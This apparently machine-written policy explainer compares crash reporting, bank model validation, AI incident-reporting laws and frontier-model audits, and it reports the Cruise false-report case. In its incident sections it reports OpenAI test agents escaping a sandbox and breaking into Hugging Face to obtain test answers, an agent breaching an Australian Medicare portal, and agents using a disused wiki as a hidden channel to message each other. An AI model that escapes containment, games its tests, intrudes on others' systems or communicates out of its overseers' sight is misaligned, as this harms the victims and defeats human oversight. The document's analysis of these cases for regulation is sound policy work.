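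Comparing companies requires a crash rate, but the order does not make them report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes and another reports 10. If the first company's cars drove 20 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 5. On the published counts alone, the safer company would look four times worse. Avride said that its incidents had become less frequent relative to its mileage, but the public cannot check this from the crash reports.

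Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, says that some manufacturers learn of crashes almost immediately from the vehicle, while others depend on owners to tell them. A manufacturer that collects little data may therefore report fewer crashes. The difference is greatest for Level 2 systems, which are mostly in privately owned cars.

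Some harms involve no crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A car that blocks an ambulance does not trigger a report if it touches nothing and does not cause another vehicle to crash.

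According to Mondaq, a legal news site, NHTSA plans a rule that would make crash reporting permanent and might fill the main gap by requiring companies to disclose fleet sizes and miles travelled. Even with those figures, a fair comparison would have to account for where the cars drive, since a mile on an empty suburban road is easier than a mile in central San Francisco.

### What Cruise left out

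Companies write the crash reports themselves, so the system depends on their honesty. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call but did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but technical problems kept the relevant part from showing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise gave the agency the full video that day, but its written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report eight days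 later. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and set up a compliance programme.

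The settlement with NHTSA also required much of the data that the general order lacks. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it had run and how many miles they had driven in each ZIP code, along with major software updates, known traffic violations and its own safety measures. So the agency can collect this information, but in this case did so only after Cruise had broken the rules.

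The omission came to light partly because there was a video, a badly injured person and a crash that had to be reported to the police. A false report about a hiring system would be much harder to catch. If a company did not report that its software had pushed qualified applicants down the list, there might be no witness, and the applicants would not know.

### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to predict defaults, set prices and detect fraud. US regulators have long encouraged them to have each model checked by people who did not build it, even when nothing has gone wrong. The guidance that established this, known as SR 11-7, dates from 2011. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

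The central idea is "effective challenge", which means that a model's reviewers need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. They validate the model by examining its design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it as customers and markets change.

If more borrowers default than a model predicted, the validators look for the cause and may have the model adjusted or rebuilt. The bank should also keep an inventory of its models and consider whether several rely on the same mistaken assumption. Internal auditors check whether the whole process works, without repeating the validation.

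This approach can work even when the bank buys a model and cannot see its code. The guidance still recommends checking the supplier's evidence and comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. An employer could likewise have someone outside the recruitment team check the system it uses to rank applicants.

The new guidance is looser than the old. In 2011 the regulators said that validators should generally have no role in developing or using the model, and that banks should review each model at least once a year. Under the 2026 text, independence still matters, but the rigour of a review matters more than the structure of the organisation, and the timing of reviews can vary. It also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

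Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for public comments on AI models, including these.

Bank validation has another weakness as a template for AI law. The guidance defines model risk as the danger of bad financial consequences, so it mainly protects the bank, not the customer. A lending model that rejects many reliable applicants from one neighbourhood may cost the bank little. Other laws prohibit discrimination in lending, but a good validation report does not show that a bank has complied with them.

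### What general-purpose systems lack

All three approaches depend on conditions that a general-purpose chatbot mostly fails to meet.

| Condition | Medical devices | Automated cars | Bank models | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | The use that the FDA reviewed | Driving, often in set areas | A stated purpose, such as predicting default | Users choose |
| Countable harm | Deaths and injuries, but not poor accuracy across patients | Crashes, but not blocked ambulances | Defaults among approved borrowers | Often no agreed definition |
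| Known amount of use | Usually absent from reports | Companies know it but need not report it | The bank knows it | The provider knows it |
| Access to outcomes | Hospitals have many of them | Vehicles and owners record them | The bank has them for approved borrowers | Users rarely report them |
| Regulator with data | Yes, but reports are incomplete | Yes, from named companies | Yes, through bank supervision | Depends on the country and the use |

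The most serious gap is that a chatbot has no defined use. A sepsis model is wrong if it gives a high score to someone who never develops sepsis. But a chatbot may draft a poem, explain a contract and advise on a rash within an hour, and a single error rate for all three would mean very little. The chatbot's provider also sees the conversation but not how the rash progressed afterwards.

General-purpose systems can still cause harms that people can recognise and count, such as breaking into another company's computers. Reports modelled on those for car crashes suit these events, and some AI laws now require them. They work less well for harms made up of many slightly worse decisions.

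A general-purpose model gains a defined use when a company builds it into a product for one task. For example, independent validators can test a system that only ranks applicants much as they would test a credit model, though they would still lack outcomes for the rejected applicants. Updates are harder to handle. A device maker controls its updates, so it can promise the FDA that it will test the next one in a specific way, but a software company that rents its model depends on its supplier.

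## When must a failure be reported, and to whom?

AI laws mostly require a report only after a failure has caused serious harm. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, and it was unclear whether these laws required the company to tell anyone.

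Reporting duties are new. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### The rules compared

The Article 73 entries in the table follow the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* is the source for the deadlines in the EU's code of practice. Developers, including OpenAI, have signed this voluntary code to show how they will meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The definition of a critical safety incident is from SB 53, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues.

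| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Article 73 does not provide for publication |
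| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents, and cybersecurity breaches under the code | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission may confirm that a report exists |
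| California, SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Individual reports are exempt from public records law |
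| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from 2028 |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 defines catastrophic risk the same way California and New York do. Under all three laws, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

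New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk names the recipient of the reports. The entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the 24-hour deadline and the date of the first annual report.

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two run from different events. California's 15 days run from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. If a developer notices strange behaviour on 1 March and concludes on 25 March that it was a critical safety incident, New York's report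 is due on 28 March. California's is due on 16 March if "discovery" means noticing the event, or on 9 April if it means reaching the conclusion.

Under California's state code, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state can pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley.

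### Would the ranking system's provider have to report?

Suppose the EU's high-risk rules already apply to the company that sells the ranking system. An incident or malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. The Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% might therefore be a malfunction, but the company would not have to report it if the only result was worse shortlists.

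The answer changes if the system has been marking down applicants from one ethnic group. The draft guidance covers large-scale infringements of fundamental rights and gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the infringement, or probably did. The 15 days are a maximum, and the company can send an incomplete report first.

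After reporting, the company must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days after the report to take appropriate measures, and must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Medical devices and some other products have their own reporting rules, so Article 73 requires their makers to report only rights infringements.

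If the AI company sold a ranking system built on its own model, it would instead report to the AI Office under the 2026 amendment reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The AI Office would pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based.

The EU AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The guidance was still a draft at the end of May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have finalised it since. Companies want it because, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. On the Commission's reading of the Act, though,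 no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 73 does not yet require anyone to report.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

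Arnold and Llerena apply the shared state definition to these events. Three of its four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and it has three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts do not establish whether they tried to hide it. They may simply have used every available means to solve the task.
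- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing cyber skills in a closed environment and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

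They conclude that the breach was arguably not reportable. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, go further and say it did not trigger SB 53. That is probably right, but stated too definitely. The paper summarises the law as covering behaviour "outside of an evaluation", but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would have raised the same doubts.

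The case for a duty to report is stronger under EU law. Article 73 does not apply because the agents were not a high-risk system, but Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under the Act, though similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

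The main difficulty is that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. If she is wrong, a developer could have to report a break-in by its weaker public model but not one by its stronger internal model.

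### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

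None of the laws in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's law has three categories based on harm, and the incident's effects were too minor for any of them. The fourth category requires evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI and that the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the reported facts establish neither. The result would be the same under New York's law once it is in force. Article 73 requires a provider of a high-risk system to report to the EU member state where the incident occurred, so it does not cover an incident in Australia.

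Article 55 is again the most likely source of a duty to report. If the model was on the EU market and the intrusion counted as a cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI would have had five days to report it to the AI Office. As Arnold and Llerena note, Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share such information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Without such an agreement, Australia would not have known about the intrusion even if OpenAI had complied fully with EU law.

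All the recipients in the table are public agencies, usually in the jurisdiction that wrote the law, and none is the organisation whose computers an agent has entered. Data breach laws generally require whoever held the data to report a breach, but that organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. In this case, the most useful rule would have been one requiring the developer to warn the victim. Information Age reports that the Australian government is planning tougher AI rules.

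### Incidents without obvious harm

Another OpenAI incident shows how uncertain the EU reporting threshold is. Over two months in the spring, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, which they used to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, but OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. According to TNW, a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay.

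OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

A reporting duty also fails if the developer does not notice the problem, and it was outside researchers who discovered the wiki. The Commission later sought information without waiting for reports, asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

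### Do recorded incidents show any sign of these duties?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence of monitoring and reporting in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures based largely on news stories. They narrowed 1,365 records to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of deployed systems, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes.

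They then compared the incidents with nine provisions: two from the AI Act, five from NIST's voluntary framework and two from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They used an automated search for keywords and other recorded details to class each applicable incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

The search found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 for 77.1% of incidents, and no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents to which Article 73 would apply. Organisations recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5% of all cases, typically after the harm had occurred and outsiders had pressured them. For 92.2% of the 219 incidents covered by the GDPR, there was not enough evidence for a verdict.

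These figures do not measure how often companies broke the law. Articles 72 and 73 did not apply when nearly all of the incidents happened, and they cover only high-risk systems on the EU market. Journalists may also have no reason to mention a company's monitoring programme. The paper acknowledges that missing evidence may reflect poor documentation rather than a failure to comply, but its headline figures still count many records without evidence as non-compliant. It also reports that 99.6% of incidents lacked a data protection impact assessment, but that percentage seems to be based on all 480 incidents, including the 261 to which the GDPR did not apply.

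Organisations detected only 24 of the paper's 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% were at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues describe internal monitoring as a strong indicator of compliance and perhaps a cause of it. They warn that the sample is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

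Their caveats do not mention a more basic problem. They used two criteria to judge compliance with Article 72, and one was how the incident came to light. An incident caught by a company's own monitoring was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring by definition. The gap between 87.5% and 5.3% is little evidence of whether monitoring improves anything else.

The 5% share of internal detections is also unreliable, because failures that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely reach the news. Other failures go unreported because the people affected do not know about them, as when a rejected applicant does not know that a system ranked her too low. Databases differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether the same failure in many deployments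 is one incident or many. Like the reports on medical devices and car crashes, these records do not show how much people used each system, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

### How broad should the definition be?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws are far too narrow. Governments would learn that an AI system had killed 50 people even without a report, so reports are more useful earlier, when an event reveals an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. They also object that a company must decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has increased, before it knows whether to report. An investigation prompted by the report should answer those questions.

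They would require a report when the information is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or cyberattacks, and security failures would qualify. Deception or loss of control would also qualify, but a failure could be reportable without either. This rule would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare one.

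One argument against a broad definition is that it would produce too many reports. If one chatbot conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a service with 100 million conversations a month has 10,000 harmful ones, or more than 300 a day. An agency that received a report on each would struggle to find the few that mattered. The US car regulator has already had to cut duplicate crash reports.

Broad reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that tests its agents thoroughly will find more near misses than a careless rival, and will look worse if the reports become public or lead to penalties. The Commission has tried to reduce this fear by making clear in its template for general-purpose models that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Arnold and Llerena warn that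 if a company has to disclose only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid disclosure by assessing less.

One remedy is to match the reporting burden to the severity of the event. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports on a wide range of events and detailed reports on a narrower group. A company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice and explain later, while less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They would also let agencies revise the categories and demand facts missing from the first report, such as how long the company took to detect the breach.

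Confidential reporting of near misses is another option. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI. US pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. AI developers could similarly report near misses to a body that removes names and publishes the patterns. Arnold and Llerena support anonymised and aggregated reports.

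Confidentiality can limit outside analysis, though. Much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from outside experts, including employees of rival companies, who could discuss it because OpenAI had published an account. A confidential system would also have to let the agency warn organisations at risk. If an AI agent exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software, other users of that software need to know before the next annual summary.

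## Which rules subject the largest AI developers to outside review?

Illinois is the only US state that requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California and New York require these companies to publish their safety plans but not to have them independently checked. In the EU, developers that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models have agreed to let outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with two exceptions. Six US companies have also promised the White House to hire auditors, but the promise is not legally binding.

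### Judging a company by its own promises

Most of these rules build on the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will keep its models from causing a catastrophe. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how the developer will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. Several companies published frameworks before any law required it.

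An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without judging whether the promises were good enough. Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and a second promises only that it "may" consult outside experts. Each releases ten models. The first developer has nine tested, and the second has none tested. An auditor who checked each company against its own framework would find a breach only at the first. If a common standard required an outside test of every model, the auditor would find one failure at the first developer and ten at the second.

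Auditing companies against their own frameworks can therefore reward vagueness. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes wording that no auditor could meaningfully test: "we may also solicit external expert input". The vague commitments that Sidhu and colleagues found in Meta's framework would be similarly hard to audit.

Lawmakers have accepted this weakness partly because there is no agreed common standard. Experts still dispute which tests of a model's abilities are informative, and nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe the way a bank's validators compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

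### What Illinois will require

Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, only large frontier developers need a framework and an audit. The Act defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

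A start-up with revenue of $400 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028 would qualify as large on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 1 April. The company that sells the ranking system has no duties under the Act because it rents its model. The AI company that trained the model may have to hire an auditor, but the audit would cover catastrophic risks, not whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

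From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that the developer applies
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
- its response to critical safety incidents
- the risks from models that it uses only internally

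The developer must review the framework every year. It can weaken a promise, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The same section covers the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal risks that developers send to the state, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the Act does not clearly require the auditor to check that the developer reported every incident to the state. The auditor could still check whether the developer followed its own plan for handling incidents.

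The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. It must also describe the audit's methods and evidence, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

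The audit's scope depends partly on the phrase "internal controls", which the Act does not define, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. An auditor who reads the phrase broadly might test whether the safeguards against misuse work, while one who reads it narrowly would only look at who is responsible for them. NYU Stern's centre reads the law narrowly, as a check of compliance and not of whether the safeguards are adequate. The Act mostly supports that reading, because it requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum level of safety.

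Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally say what sort of information it removed and why. It must keep the full version for as long as it has a frontier model in use and for five years afterward. It is less clear whether officials can see the full version.

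The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029. If a developer fails to have an audit done, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators", and a report that finds such a breach could be used as evidence against the developer that paid for it.

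### How California and New York dropped their audits

The Illinois law otherwise closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California and New York laws, which both began as stronger proposals, require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

California's legislature first passed an audit requirement in 2024, in SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to get an annual independent audit from 2026. It also would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given auditors a vague standard, but one the company did not write. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

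SB 53 replaced it the following year. A July 2025 version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause in September, shortly before passing the bill. The final law only requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved with each new model. A developer that used no outside assessors can comply by stating that.

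According to NYU Stern's centre, New York's legislature passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but the state "quietly stripped" it from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, three technology trade groups opposed the audit, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Both companies already published frameworks, and a law requiring audits of every large developer would subject their rivals to the same scrutiny.

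### Outside evaluators in the EU code

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, but the Act does not require outside evaluators. The commitment to use them is in the safety and security chapter of the code of practice.

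Companies that sign this chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. There are two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. The company can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, but could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

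The developer has to justify either exception in a report to the AI Office. While few organisations can test frontier models, the exception for failed searches could still excuse the companies that most need an evaluator.

An evaluator under the code tests what the model can do, such as whether it can help an amateur break into a power company's network. An auditor in Illinois instead checks whether the developer followed its framework, and could do so without testing the model.

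Much of the outside testing under the code takes place before release. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback, paying for reports of flaws and watching public forums for signs of misuse. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, so that the evaluators can find problems the company did not look for. A developer must update its report to the AI Office if it learns something that undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

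Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Outside evaluation is therefore optional in the EU, but a developer that does without it may have to justify that decision.

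### The White House accord

Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to a future technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

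1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

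The external auditor's task is broader under the accord than in Illinois. A company could follow its framework perfectly and still have controls that fail, and only the accord clearly includes checking for such failures in the auditor's task.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

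The original accord contained no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

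The auditors are due to start a month before the standards they might use are ready. That could be useful if the companies want advice on the standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later be judging its own work. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits. The accord also fails to define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. Desai (2026) raises this objection in *Schellman CEO*, though her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

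| Rule | Outside review | What the reviewer checks | Who receives the results | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None required | – | – | Binding, but without an audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | None required | – | – | Binding from January 2027, but without an audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Whether the developer met the Act's duties and followed its framework | The public and state officials, with redactions | Binding |
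| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | What the model can do and how risky it is | The AI Office | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| White House accord | External auditor or evaluator, hired by 31 December 2026 | Whether internal controls work | A committee of the company's board | None |

### Federal bills and state law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and Trump continues to oppose one. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

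The most detailed federal plan for audits is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and supervise "independent verification organisations", and large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them. Licensing would address the question of who is competent to audit, which the Illinois law leaves to developers and auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

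Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

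A federal law that expressly overrides state rules on frontier models could end the Illinois audit, even if nothing equivalent replaces it. If Congress leaves state law alone, the Illinois Act avoids duplication by letting a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved. The state may approve one only if it requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports. Federal audits by licensed organisations might meet that test, but the White House accord would not, because its four layers include no duty to report incidents to the government.

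The federal government relies on developers' cooperation both before and after a model's release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before launch, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asks Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. When the terms of a review are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewed model met a demanding standard, or any standard.

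### Publish, audit or promise?

The best argument for requiring publication without an audit is that governments do not yet know what to demand. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that early rules may entrench methods that do not work, but delay leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The trade groups that opposed SB 315 argued that an audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. An audit might then reassure people without giving them much information. Unlike a voluntary pledge, SB 53 also binds companies that would never sign one, and it makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk illegal.

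Supporters of audits reply that publication is of limited use if nobody can check what a company publishes. A reader of a safety report cannot tell whether the company ran a test properly or left out a worse result. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, saying California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff might have found those warnings, which people who had only the company's published framework had almost no chance of finding.

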